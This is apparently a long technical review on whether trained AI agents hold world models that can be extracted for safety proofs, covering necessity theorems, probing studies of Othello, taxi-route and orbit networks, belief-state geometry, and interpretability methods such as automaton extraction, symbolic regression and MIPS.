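The best first action changes at k = 3, which gives an estimate of 3/10 = 0.3. In general, the change comes at the median number of successes, which is always within one of N times P. An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but only where the two branches have similar chances of success. At k = 2, the worse branch is 62% as likely to succeed as the better one, so an agent with δ = 0.1 still has to choose action b. An agent with δ = 0.4 could choose action a, and the estimate would then be 0.2.

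A goal with N tries has depth 2N + 1, with one sub-goal for the first action and two for each try. The algorithm reads only the agent's first action, so the agent doesn't have to carry out the tries. Repeating the procedure for every combination of s, a and s′ gives the full transition function.

The method needs goals with more than one step. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of a myopic agent, one that is optimal for every goal about the next state, can't be used to bound any single transition probability. Such an agent has to identify the action most likely to reach the goal, which doesn't require knowing the probability of success. The proof uses an environment where all actions have the same effect. Every choice is then optimal, so any choice is compatible with any probability between 0 and 1.

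### Rare events

The theorem doesn't strictly cover the water tank, whose valve sticks with probability 0.001 per step, because a valve that sticks permanently leaves the agent in a state it can't get out of. Nor does it cover any other irreversible accident, and those are the accidents a safety specification is most likely to be about. Even if we assume that a repair crew can always restore the tank, the bound for the valve is much weaker than it looks.

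For a perfect agent (δ = 0) and goals of depth 101, the error in estimating a probability of 0.001 can be as large as √(2 × 0.001 × 0.999 / 100), or about 0.0045, which is over four times the probability itself. If a model's predictions went wrong with probability 0.0045 at each step, a proof based on that model would guarantee safety over 1,000 steps with a probability of only about 1%.

At this depth, even a perfect agent's choices don't reveal the fault. Depth 101 allows 50 tries, and the valve has a 95% chance of not sticking in any of them. "At most k times" is therefore the better branch even when k is zero, so the estimate is exactly zero. Extraction would produce the faulty tank model with the missing transition, even if the agent knew precisely how often valves stick. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure treats small enough probabilities as zero, and that at any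 finite depth there may be rare transitions the agent doesn't have to learn.

The next table gives the depth at which a perfect agent's choices first show that an event is possible, and the depth at which the bound guarantees its probability to within 10%.

| Probability of the event | Depth needed to reveal it | Depth needed for 10% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15 | 1,801 |
| 0.01 | 139 | 19,801 |
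| 0.001 | 1,387 | 199,801 |
| 0.000001 | about 1.4 million | about 200 million |

The last column is pessimistic for a perfect agent. Such an agent's switching point is always within one of the expected number, so 10,000 tries, or a depth of about 20,000, would be enough for the valve. This reduction doesn't apply to an agent with a substantial failure rate. In both cases, the theorem is weakest on rare events, which matter most for a safety proof.

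The assumption of competence is also hard to check. Testing directly whether an agent meets its failure rate on the valve goals requires watching it attempt them, and a single attempt runs the pump for thousands of steps. Counting how often the valve stuck during those steps would give the probability without extracting it from the agent. The theorem is more useful when there are other reasons to trust the agent, such as a long record of success on related goals, though someone must still argue that the record carries over.

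### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested extraction on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most 5 possible outcomes. They trained ten agents for each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 random steps. They used a simpler version of the algorithm, in which each goal gives the agent a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures.

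With goals up to depth 10, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.171 for the least experienced agents and 0.066 for the most experienced. The most experienced agents' error fell to 0.034 at depth 50, but only to 0.031 at depth 600. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about the error, but the average error still fell with depth at about the rate the theorem would predict. This is encouraging, because real agents will also fail at some goals.

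The agents were an easy test, though, because each one planned with an explicit world model it had built from its experience. The algorithm saw only the resulting choices. The experiment doesn't test whether the method works on a network trained without an explicit world model.

The remaining error probably came from the agents' lack of data. In 10,000 steps, an agent tries each of the 100 combinations of state and action 100 times on average. If an outcome has a true probability of 0.2, an estimate from 100 observations is typically off by about 0.03. So the algorithm seems to have recovered nearly everything the agents had learned, but anyone with the same logs could have got about as good a model by counting outcomes. Extraction becomes worthwhile when the agent has learned from data that people no longer have or can't easily interpret.

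### Random choices and simpler goals

Many trained agents choose partly at random, which the 2025 theorem doesn't allow. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to such agents, but requires a failure rate below one half. An agent that tossed a coin between the two branches would always succeed at least half as often as the best agent, yet nothing could be learned from its choices. When the requirement is met, the error still falls as 1/√n, but with larger constants. ARIA, the agency behind Safeguarded AI, funded the work.

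Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. An either-or goal with ten tries is a list of 1,024 sequences, one for each pattern of successes and failures, and the number doubles with each additional try. Each simpler goal has only two sequences, a run of successes and a run of failures, much like those in the 2025 experiment. If P is 0.3, a perfect agent prefers three failures in a row (34%) to one success (30%), but it prefers one success to four failures in a row (24%). Those two choices show that P is between 0.276 and 0.318. Cifuentes proves that with enough such comparisons the error falls as log n/n, faster than the 2025 bound.

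These goals estimate the valve's probability of sticking surprisingly well. A perfect agent would choose a run with no sticking over a single instance of sticking until the run is 6,905 steps long, a depth of 13,811. That switching point gives the probability to within about 0.01%, and an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 would still give it to within about 1.5%. But at that length each plan succeeds only about once in a thousand attempts, so the estimate relies on the agent choosing well between two plans that almost always fail. Few developers would train for that skill, and ordinary tests would hardly measure it.

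*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) relaxes the assumption that the agent is competent at every goal. The agent only has to do well on average over the test goals, and it may choose at random. The estimate sums the agent's probability of betting on "more than k" over all values of k. If the agent falls short of the best success rate by 1% on average, and each goal involves 10,000 tries, the average error over all transitions is at most about 0.03.

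That assumption suits real agents better, but it weakens the guarantee. Deeper goals can make the error bound arbitrarily small in the 2025 theorem, but Nayebi's bound never falls below the agent's average shortfall. The error is also an average over all transitions, so the recovered model could leave out the sticking valve and still easily meet the bound.

Nayebi also works out what kind of causal knowledge the recovered model contains. If choosing an action counts as an intervention, the model gives the probable results of stopping the pump and of leaving it on. It generally can't be used to determine what would have happened in a particular case if the agent had acted differently. A specification that defined harm by comparing the actual outcome with that alternative would need additional information. Richens and colleagues explain that a transition function also doesn't determine which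 of two variables in the same state causes the other. An agent needs to know this to cope with changed environments, but not to pursue many goals in one environment.

### Hidden states and memory

When the agent can't see the full state, the results depend on how the goals are phrased. Cifuentes proves that if the goals refer to the true states, the transition probabilities remain recoverable even when all states look the same to the agent. The goals have no deadline, so moving at random eventually produces the required tries, and the agent only has to know which branch is more likely. It may achieve its goal without ever knowing it has. Cifuentes calls the result counterintuitive and notes that it might not hold with a penalty for taking too long.

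The guarantee can disappear if the goals refer only to observations, which is the more realistic case because people normally give an AI tasks in terms that it can observe. For example, in an environment where every state looks the same, the best policy doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so no amount of questioning could recover them.

Nayebi therefore aims for predictions of observations instead of hidden transition probabilities. A test is a sequence of actions and a possible result, for example "run the pump for ten steps and see the alarm light up". If the agent does well at betting for or against such results, it must usually know which ones are more likely than not. Simple bets can't reveal more than that, because an agent that thinks the alarm has a 60% chance and one that thinks it has a 90% chance would both bet on it.

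Asking the agent to choose between the test and a lottery with known odds solves this. An agent that prefers the alarm to a 70% lottery but not to an 80% lottery puts the alarm's probability between 70% and 80%. Nayebi shows that with K evenly spaced lotteries, the average squared error is at most 1/(4K²) plus twice the average shortfall. With ten lotteries and a perfect agent, the typical error would be 0.05 or less. The result is a list of predictions for chosen tests after chosen histories. Turning this list into a compact set of rules that a verifier could run forward also requires assuming that the predictions follow linear dynamics, an assumption Nayebi expects to hold only in restricted settings.

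Nayebi and Yamin et al. both prove that such agents need memory. In Nayebi's version, if two histories end with the same observation but call for opposite, confident bets, an agent that stores them identically must lose on at least one. Yamin et al. consider an agent that works in several environments without being told which one it is in. If two environments require different actions in the same state, a near-optimal agent's memory in that state must differ between them. Someone extracting a model can therefore look for these distinctions in the agent's memory, but the proofs guarantee only the distinctions that affect the agent's choices. For example, an agent doesn't need to remember whether a valve is stuck if its goals never depend on it.

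To get transition probabilities from memory, Yamin and colleagues also assume that the memory is sufficient to predict the value of every action for a family of goals about the next state. A program can then compute approximate next-state probabilities from the memory. The result is sound but unsurprising, because this is close to assuming that the memory already contains those probabilities.

They tested the idea in ForkWorld, a small grid in which a corridor leads to a fork and the agent must reach either the upper or the lower end. In one of two hidden conditions, the up and down controls are swapped. Agents without memory succeeded 19% of the time. Agents with a recurrent network, which carries information from step to step, succeeded 75% to 78% of the time, and agents that saw the last few states and actions reached 88%. When an agent first arrived at the fork, a simple classifier applied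 to its internal state identified the condition no better than chance. After the agent had tried one arm and come back, the classifier was right at least 97% of the time for every agent with memory.

Yamin and colleagues then trained a second network to predict the agent's next position at the fork from its internal state and action. For one recurrent agent, this network was wrong 17% of the time, compared with 46% for always guessing the most common outcome. For the agent that succeeded most often, the figures were 33% and 47%. Some of these errors were unavoidable, because the agent can't know the condition on its first visit. Still, even in a world with only two conditions and completely predictable movement, the most successful agent with memory was not the one whose dynamics were easiest to decode.

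### From the theorems to a usable model

Of all these results, the 2025 theorem comes closest to providing what a safety proof needs. It covers actions the agent would never choose on its own, because the agent can be given a goal that requires them. For example, someone could ask about running the pump with a stuck valve, even if the agent always stops the pump when the valve sticks. The theorem also yields an ordinary table of transition probabilities, which existing verification programs can read.

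But people have to supply the states and actions in advance. The algorithm takes s, a and s′ as inputs and returns a number, so it only fills in the numbers for a model whose structure somebody has already written. If nobody has thought of a stuck valve as a possible state, nobody can ask about it, however well the agent understands valves. For an agent that works from camera images or text, choosing the states is a large part of writing a world model, and the theorem doesn't help with it.

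The number of questions is another obstacle. As Nayebi notes, the 2025 proof uses a set of goals whose size grows with the number of actions, the depth, and the square of the number of states. The environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transition probabilities. Ten water tanks, with about a million combined states, have about a trillion for every action. The binary search over k that Richens and colleagues suggest reduces the work for each probability but not the number of probabilities. Treating the tanks as independent would reduce that number enormously, but people would have to know that they are independent.

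The error bound also doesn't guarantee a sound abstraction. An estimate of zero for a rare accident falls within the bound, yet it rules out an accident that can happen. A more careful extractor could keep the whole range of probabilities consistent with the agent's choices and let the verifier assume the worst. If a perfect agent bets that the valve won't stick in 50 tries, the probability of sticking is at most about 1.4% per try, and a model that allowed any probability up to that limit would include the true one.

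The drawback is that the model would also allow for impossible accidents. A perfect agent would make the same bet about a tank that overflows while its valve is working, so the model would have to allow for up to a 1.4% chance of that at every step. No policy that runs the pump for long could pass. The extractor would need goals with about 69,000 tries to limit the risk from this one impossible accident to 1% over 1,000 steps. People could use physical knowledge to rule the accident out at once, so the best use of extraction may be to fill in probabilities that people can't derive, while people exclude the transitions they know to be impossible.

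None of these theorems shows where a network stores its world model. The 2025 algorithm needs only the agent's choices, so it would work on a system whose weights are secret. Richens and colleagues point out that a network's activations determine its policy, so the activations of any sufficiently capable agent must encode the world model too. But the encoding could be spread across the whole network in a form that no known tool can read. The theorem also doesn't prove that the agent uses the model to plan.

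The theorem as stated is about accuracy rather than faithfulness, since it assumes that the agent does well in the real environment. Richens and colleagues also describe a variant that assumes the agent is nearly optimal according to its own model. The same algorithm then recovers what the agent believes, with the same error bound. This would help an auditor find the agent's mistakes, but it would not suit a safety proof, because the recovered model would contain the same mistakes.

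Richens and colleagues also conclude that where an environment's dynamics are too complex or unpredictable to learn, no agent can be guaranteed to be competent at long tasks without learning as it goes. If an environment such as an economy met the theorem's assumptions, any agent in it would either have learned accurate transition probabilities or fall short of the required competence on some goals. A developer who extracted a model from the agent without knowing which was the case would have no error bound to give the verifier.

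## Do trained networks hold a coherent model of the world?

The necessity theorems concern agents that are competent at a very wide range of goals, which most real networks are not. Researchers have examined several of these networks to see whether they contain one consistent model or a collection of local rules that predict well. The difference matters for extraction because contradictory local rules can't be combined into a single transition function.

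### The Othello network

The best-known early evidence for a world model comes from Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip each other's discs. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict the next move from a list of earlier moves. They did not give the networks the rules or show them a board.

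Li's team then trained a probe, a small program that predicts some fact from a network's activations. This probe predicted what occupied each square of the board and was right for nearly all of them. When the team altered the activations so that the probe's output matched a different board, the network began to predict moves that were legal on that board. The network was therefore using the board state encoded in its activations to predict moves.

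### Two routes to the same corner

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave transformers a similar task, using taxi routes in Manhattan, in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. The networks never saw the street map, which has 4,580 intersections. After training, the next turn they predicted was valid nearly 100% of the time, and the network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path for 97% of new trips.

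Valid next moves are weak evidence of a world model, though. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 that has seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, and is played until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, since columns are rarely full, yet it keeps no record of the board. They prove that a network whose next moves are always right has recovered the underlying rules, but a network that is nearly always right may still be far from recovering them.

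Their own test checks whether a network gives the same continuations to two histories that lead to the same state. They choose two routes that end at the same intersection, with the same destination still ahead. The network generates 30 continuations of the first route, and it passes only if it also gives every turn in them a probability above 1% after the second route. A companion test checks whether the network can tell which continuations are possible from one state but not from another.

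| Training routes | Valid next turns | Location read correctly by a probe | Same state treated the same | Differences between states found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest paths with simulated traffic | 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the street map implied by each network's routes, using a program that added a false street only when a route couldn't be drawn without one. Even the random-walk network's map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would need flyovers. Occasional errors don't explain this, because when the team added errors to correct routes at the same rate, the map looked much more like Manhattan.

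The network trained on shortest paths also performed poorly when forced to take detours. When random valid turns replaced 1% of its turns, the share of its trips that were valid fell from 99% to 69%, and at 10% it fell to 8%. The network trained on random walks still completed 97% of trips when half of its turns were replaced.

That robustness suggests that the random-walk network is better than its 50% score implies. If the 30 continuations contain 1,000 turns, and each turn has an independent 0.07% chance of falling below the threshold, the network will fail half the time. A map with so few errors would be very good for navigation, but a safety proof requires greater accuracy, since the faulty water-tank model was wrong about only one step in a thousand.

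The same test gave very different results for two of the original Othello networks, although both had done well on the older tests, including the probe for the board. The network trained on synthetic games treated identical boards the same 98% of the time, while the one trained on championship games almost never did.

### State and dynamics

In the taxi experiment, a probe could read the taxi's location from the shortest-path network 91% of the time, but the network treated two routes to the same place consistently only 10% of the time. A network can therefore represent a state, such as the taxi's location, without reliably representing the dynamics, which are the rules for where each turn leads.

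A verifier needs to know both the present state and how actions change it. A probe that perfectly detected a stuck valve would make a good alarm for the water tank. But to prove that the cut-off policy is safe, the verifier must also know what each action leads to once the valve has stuck, and no reading of the present state contains that information.

Language models can learn to predict the effects of actions. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports single-step accuracy of about 99% for models that predict the next state in structured text environments. But if errors were independent, such a model would get through 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) describes this build-up of small errors as the typical way that long predictions fail.

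### Kepler or Newton

A network can predict planetary orbits well without learning the dynamics that researchers expect. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and three co-authors trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of the planets' next positions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

Newton's laws determine the next position from the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. If the network had organised its knowledge around these quantities, it should give similar answers for similar states after a little extra training on a new function of them. The team tried this with 100 small datasets, and the network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

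When the team trained the network to predict forces, its nonsensical law of gravity also changed with the data. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, one of which made the force depend on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. A simple method that received the true state recovered Newton's law from every sample, so the data were good enough to recover the law.

The paper's explanation is that networks group together states that allow the same next step. When the team trained an Othello network to output the board, its boards were often wrong but had the same legal moves as the real ones. Such grouping would be dangerous in the water tank. While the tank is less than half full, a stuck valve and a working one have the same effect on the water level, so a network that grouped them would miss the fault while there was still plenty of time to stop the pump.

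However, the grouping can't be complete. In the same paper, an Othello transformer first trained to predict moves then learned to identify which colour had more discs with 96% accuracy, against 75% for one trained from scratch. The pretrained transformer must have kept a good deal of information about the board.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation for the orbit result. The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and started with an unrelated code for each, so it had to learn from data which bins were neighbours, and it learned this only roughly. When Liu and colleagues examined the released network, its codes for the points on a circular orbit formed four blurred clusters, which didn't give it the accurate distances it needed to calculate gravity.

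They then trained new networks on plain coordinates and varied how many past positions each was given. From a network given 100 positions, a probe could recover the shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but the forces less well (about 0.9). From a network given only two, it could recover the forces almost perfectly (0.999), but the ellipse less well (0.9). The first network had apparently learned Kepler's model, in which planets follow ellipses, and the second had learned Newton's.

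Kepler's model is coherent, and the network that used it predicted more accurately. But an ellipse describes the path of an undisturbed planet. If a spacecraft fires its engine, its old ellipse no longer applies, and a model made only of ellipses can't account for the thrust. Newton's model can, by adding the thrust as another force. So even a coherent and accurate model can be useless for proving that a spacecraft's controller is safe. Liu and colleagues used simpler data than the original experiment, so their result doesn't establish that the original network had learned Kepler's model.

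### Beliefs about hidden states

Other work looks at what networks represent when they can't observe the state directly. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, which move between hidden states and emit a symbol at each move. One simple example emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats.

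Somebody who starts watching this process at an unknown point gives each of the three positions in the cycle a probability of one third. If the first symbol is a 1, there is a two-thirds chance that the random bit comes next and a one-third chance that the fixed 0 does. These probabilities are the observer's belief state. In general, if η is the belief state and the observer sees symbol x, the new belief state is

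η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table giving, for each pair of hidden states, the probability of emitting x while moving from one to the other. The denominator, in which **1** is a column of ones, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

A belief state contains more than a prediction of the next symbol. Before seeing anything, the observer gives a 50% chance that the next symbol is 0. After seeing a 1 and then a 0, the observer gives the same 50%. But if the next symbol is a 0, the one after it has a 67% chance of being a 1 in the first case and is certain to be a 1 in the second.

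A belief over three hidden states is a point in a triangle, and for some processes these points form a fractal. Shai and colleagues found that fractal in a transformer by fitting a linear map from its 64-dimensional activations to the triangle. The pattern collapsed when they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, so the fitting procedure alone hadn't created it.

They also tested a process with 36 possible beliefs, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between beliefs (R² of 0.95) but poorly matched differences in next-symbol predictions (0.31). Here the network did distinguish between states that give the same next-symbol prediction. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes how the network's attention mechanism, which combines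 information from different positions in a sequence, updates beliefs in a constrained way.

The result extends to ordinary language models. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models, the largest with 9 billion parameters, on long sequences from 40 hidden Markov models. Linear probes recovered the beliefs about the hidden state with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. Replacing the belief in the activations with another moved the language model's predictions towards those the new belief implied, while inserting a random belief did not. However, the predictions of the language model studied most closely were typically only as accurate as those of a rule that used just the last three to five symbols.

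Networks also seem to divide the world into parts. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) finds that when the data come from several independent processes, transformers represent each in its own set of directions. This could help with the explosion in the number of states, since separate beliefs about ten four-state water tanks take 40 numbers instead of about a million. But the paper also finds that when the processes aren't independent, a network first represents them as if they were, and corrects this only gradually. A model extracted too early in training might therefore leave out a power cut that disables all ten tanks at once.

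*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extends this to two simulated agents that respond to each other's actions. A transformer that predicted their joint behaviour represented a separate belief about each agent, with an R² of at least 0.992. Changing one belief shifted the network's predictions about 98% of the way to the intended ones, though not for every process the team tried.

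These are some of the cleanest results in the field, but a probe recovers η, and a verifier needs the transition probabilities in T. The researchers already had T because they had written the process, and they used it to calculate the beliefs that the probe should find. Nobody has T for a real setting such as a hospital ward. A network that updates its beliefs correctly must implement something equivalent to T, but extracting it requires working out what the network computes as well as what it stores.

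### Scale and training

Varied training data seems to help coherence most. The random-walk taxi network did far better than the others, although it also had the most data. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because the simulated-traffic network had about 14 times as much data and 17 times as many parameters as the shortest-path network but scored no better overall. A driver who always takes the best route visits few unusual combinations of place and destination, so the routes contain little information about what happens there.

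Longer training and different objectives may also help. Vafa and colleagues trained their taxi networks on a single pass through the data. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) used six passes and reports that one pass is generally not enough for performance to level off. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) trained networks to predict several turns ahead instead of one and found that they treated routes to the same state more consistently.

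Evidence is mixed on whether larger models have more coherent world models. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues gave language models seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle, but when two sets of clues left the same seating arrangements open, it judged further clues consistently only 21% of the time. On the same measure, Llama 3 scored 18% with 8 billion parameters and 25% with 70 billion. Balcells and colleagues found weaker results in their smallest model and left the effect of scale to future work. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026) tested five architectures on eight kinds of physical dynamics and found that larger models did better in some conditions but not reliably in unfamiliar ones.

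Apparent gains in coherence can also be misleading. *Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) points out that a model can avoid contradicting itself by giving both a statement and its negation a probability of 50% or less. In the paper's comparison of Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, the larger model contradicted itself less, mainly because it committed to a statement or its negation less often.

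Tests on frontier models are scarcer. *Latent Coherence* (2026) checks whether probability estimates from seven of them satisfy the law of total probability. Suppose a model gives a 30% chance of a storm, an 80% chance that a bridge closes if there is a storm, and a 10% chance that it closes otherwise. The overall chance of closure is then 31%, so a model that answers 50% when asked directly is inconsistent. Coherence varied about 4.5-fold between the models. Persistent contradictions were tied to particular questions, were unrelated to how long the model reasoned, and tended to accompany wrong answers.

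*NewtPhys* (2026) tested 66 vision models on physical scenes. The models could often identify an object's material but struggled to estimate its density or mass. Frontier models did best. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) gave three reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, ten force values for each orbit and asked them to predict the rest. Their answers were mostly poor, but the prompt never mentioned forces, so a model could have known Newton's law without realising that it applied. None of these studies repeats the two-histories test on a current frontier model, so it is still unknown how coherent such models are by that standard.

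### No model, or the wrong probe?

The failures could mean that the networks contain no coherent model. The detour results are the best evidence for this, because they measure behaviour and don't depend on finding the right activations. If the shortest-path network had a usable street map, one forced turn would rarely keep it from reaching the destination. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* also cites an analysis that found a "bag of heuristics" inside an Othello network.

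The tests could also have missed a model that a network did have. Neel Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that probes for an Othello board give different results depending on whether they label discs by colour or by whether they belong to the player whose turn it is. Shai and colleagues could find the 36 beliefs only by combining activations from every layer, so a probe of the last layer alone would have missed them. The orbit networks with long memories encoded ellipses, so a search for forces would have found only a rough match. Even the two-histories test assumes that the researchers have defined the state correctly. A network that distinguished between arriving at a corner from the north and from the west would fail the test even if its model were consistent.

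Probes can also produce false positives. Balcells and colleagues warn that linear regression can find structure in activations that don't encode it, so experiments that alter the activations provide stronger evidence than probes alone.

The lack of a usable map seems to better explain the results for the taxi networks trained on shortest paths. For orbits, the new experiments make it more likely that researchers tested for the wrong model. If a network has no model, no extraction tool can recover one, and the developer has to retrain the network on more varied data. A network with a model in an unexpected form instead requires a tool that can find the model's variables without being told what they are. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their own method is limited in this respect, since they knew to look for ellipses and forces only from the work of Kepler and Newton.

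## Can interpretability turn a trained network into an explicit model?

Interpretability can turn small networks that have learned a single rule into explicit models. Researchers have extracted short programs from such networks, and a few of these programs express exact laws of motion. But the networks were tiny compared with today's language models, and most had learned tasks that a programmer could solve in a few lines of code.

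Extraction is useful only if it produces a model much shorter than the network, so how well it works depends on whether the network's knowledge has a short description.

### Automata

One of the simplest explicit models is a finite automaton, a list of states with a table that gives the next state for each current state and input. The table is a transition function without probabilities. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) extracted automata from recurrent networks that had learned to accept some strings of symbols and reject others.

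Suppose a network accepts strings with an even number of 1s. It accepts the empty string and rejects "1", so these two strings must lead to different states. It also accepts "11", and when the extraction program adds more symbols to the end, the network gives the same output as it would without the "11". The program therefore assigns "11" and the empty string to the same state. The finished automaton has two states, and each 1 switches between them. Vafa and colleagues' test on taxi routes uses the same idea.

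The program can't compare its automaton with the network on every possible string, so it groups the network's hidden states into a few regions and looks for a string on which the automaton and this rough grouping disagree. It then runs the string through the network to check which is wrong. If the automaton is wrong, the program revises it, and if the grouping is wrong, the program splits a region. This resembles Chadha and Viswanathan's refinement procedure, except that the network takes the place of the real system, so the loop makes the automaton more faithful to the network but not more accurate about the real system.

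One of the networks had learned to recognise email addresses and classified every string in its training and test sets correctly, but extraction revealed that it wrongly accepted "25.net".

Automata also need a separate state for every situation the network distinguishes, so they have the same problem as the ten water tanks with a million combined states. A single formula can cover any number of states.

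### Laws of force

The closest precedent for extracting a world model comes from physics. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) trained networks to predict the motion of simulated particles that attract or repel each other. They used graph networks, which compute a "message" for each pair of particles, add up the messages reaching each particle, and turn the total into an acceleration. Physicists calculate motion similarly, by adding up the forces on a particle and dividing by its mass.

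During training, the team penalised the network for using large messages. The trained network had about as many important message components as the simulated space had dimensions, and these components matched the true forces, apart from a change of coordinates. The team then recovered the known force laws from the messages using symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of data.

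The network's structure made the search much easier because the program only had to find a formula for the force between two particles, a function of a few variables, rather than for the motion of the whole system.

The team also tried the method on a simulation of dark matter, where nobody knew the right formula. The extracted formula predicts how concentrated the dark matter is at one place from the masses of nearby structures. On unfamiliar data, it was more accurate than the network it came from, even though such a short formula can't be fully faithful to the network.

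By contrast, the forces predicted by the transformer in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* produced five different nonsensical laws of gravity. Cranmer's team knew that forces act between pairs of particles and built a network with a separate part for these forces, which the transformer lacked. Cranmer's method therefore depended on people supplying much of the world model's structure in advance, and nobody knows what the equivalent structure would be for a hospital ward or an economy.

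### Whole numbers in a hidden state

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated the whole process from training a network to producing Python code. Their method, MIPS, is an early attempt at what Tegmark and Omohundro proposed, and Tegmark is one of its authors. It works on recurrent networks of the form

hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ), yᵢ = g(hᵢ),

where x is the input, y the output and h the hidden state, a list of numbers that the network carries from one step to the next. The function f is a transition function for the hidden state, with the input in the role of an action. If the network has learned to simulate a physical system, extracting f and g therefore gives a world model of that system.

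MIPS first looks for the smallest network that can do the task, because a smaller network has less room for redundant mechanisms. It searches about 75 million possible designs, ordered by simplicity, for the first that gets every answer right on a test batch of 65,536 examples.

MIPS then simplifies the weights. Infinitely many sets of weights give the same behaviour, because the other weights can compensate for rotating or stretching the hidden state. MIPS chooses coordinates for the hidden state that make the weights as simple as possible, and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number. In one example, a network had learned to add up the last five inputs. The code from the raw network contained lines such as "next_b = b−c−d−e+x+480", while the code from the simplified network stored the last five inputs and added them.

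The next step is to find out what the hidden states represent. In a network that adds binary numbers, 10,000 hidden states fell into four tight clusters, which MIPS interpreted as encoding two bits. One bit was the output and the other was the carry, which had not been given to the network.

When a network stores whole numbers, its hidden states form a regular grid. Suppose the hidden state is a single number that only takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between neighbouring values are 1.5, 3.0 and 1.5. The largest number that divides them all evenly is 1.5, so that is the grid spacing. Since 1.7 is 1.5 × 1 plus an offset of 0.2, the four values stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5. The grid also includes 4.7, which stands for 3, even though that value never appeared in the data. For hidden states with several numbers, MIPS does the same with areas and volumes.

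MIPS can now write f and g as tables of bits or whole numbers. It searches for the simplest formulas that reproduce the tables and inserts them into a Python template.

### A spring in disguise

Three of the programs that MIPS extracted describe simple physical systems: an object under a varying push, the same object with gravity, and an object on a spring. The spring program keeps two numbers, which start at a = 64 and b = 57. At each step it receives a push x and computes

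new a = a + b − x − 57, new b = 121 − a, output = 64 − new a.

This doesn't look like a law of physics, but some algebra shows that it is one. The output is the object's position, so a is 64 minus the current position. Because b is always 121 minus the previous a, it equals the previous position plus 57. Substituting both into the first formula gives

next position = current position − previous position + push.

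The benchmark's spring follows the same rule. At each step, the force is the push minus the current position. The simulation adds the force to the velocity, then adds the new velocity to the position. Since the old velocity is the current position minus the previous one, this gives the same formula for the next position as above.

So the program is a correct transition function for the spring, but it has no variable for velocity. To check a specification that limits the object's speed, someone would first have to work out that the velocity is 121 − a − b. In the gravity program, the velocity is just 72 − a. A person can do this translation in minutes for two-variable programs like these, but with thousands of variables it could be the hardest part of the work.

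### Where MIPS fails

In a January 2024 comparison, MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, and GPT-4 Turbo solved 30 by writing code from examples. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not. Michaud and colleagues note that their benchmark cannot show that MIPS is better than language models in general. They also excluded tasks that their networks hadn't learned perfectly, so the success rate of about half applies only to networks that made no mistakes.

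Some failures came from noise. A few wrong entries in a table can make the search for a formula fail, even when a person could see the pattern. Other networks stored continuous quantities, which don't form clusters, instead of whole numbers or bits. They did this, for example, to find the most common number so far.

Size was a problem even at this scale. All 32 successes came from networks with at most seven numbers in the hidden state, and MIPS failed on all five tasks that needed more (between 18 and 81). When a hidden state stores bits, MIPS tries every way of matching clusters to bit patterns, which means 24 ways for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four.

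### Decompiling a transformer

In a transformer, each position in the text can collect information from all earlier positions through units called attention heads, whereas a recurrent network passes a single hidden state from step to step. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) translates small transformers into D-RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to a transformer's parts. One operation scores how relevant each earlier position is, another averages information using those scores, a third transforms the result at each position, and a fourth turns it into predictions.

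D-RASP is easier to read than raw activations because its variables have labels. A transformer might represent a symbol as 256 unlabelled numbers, whereas the corresponding D-RASP variable has one entry for each symbol in the alphabet.

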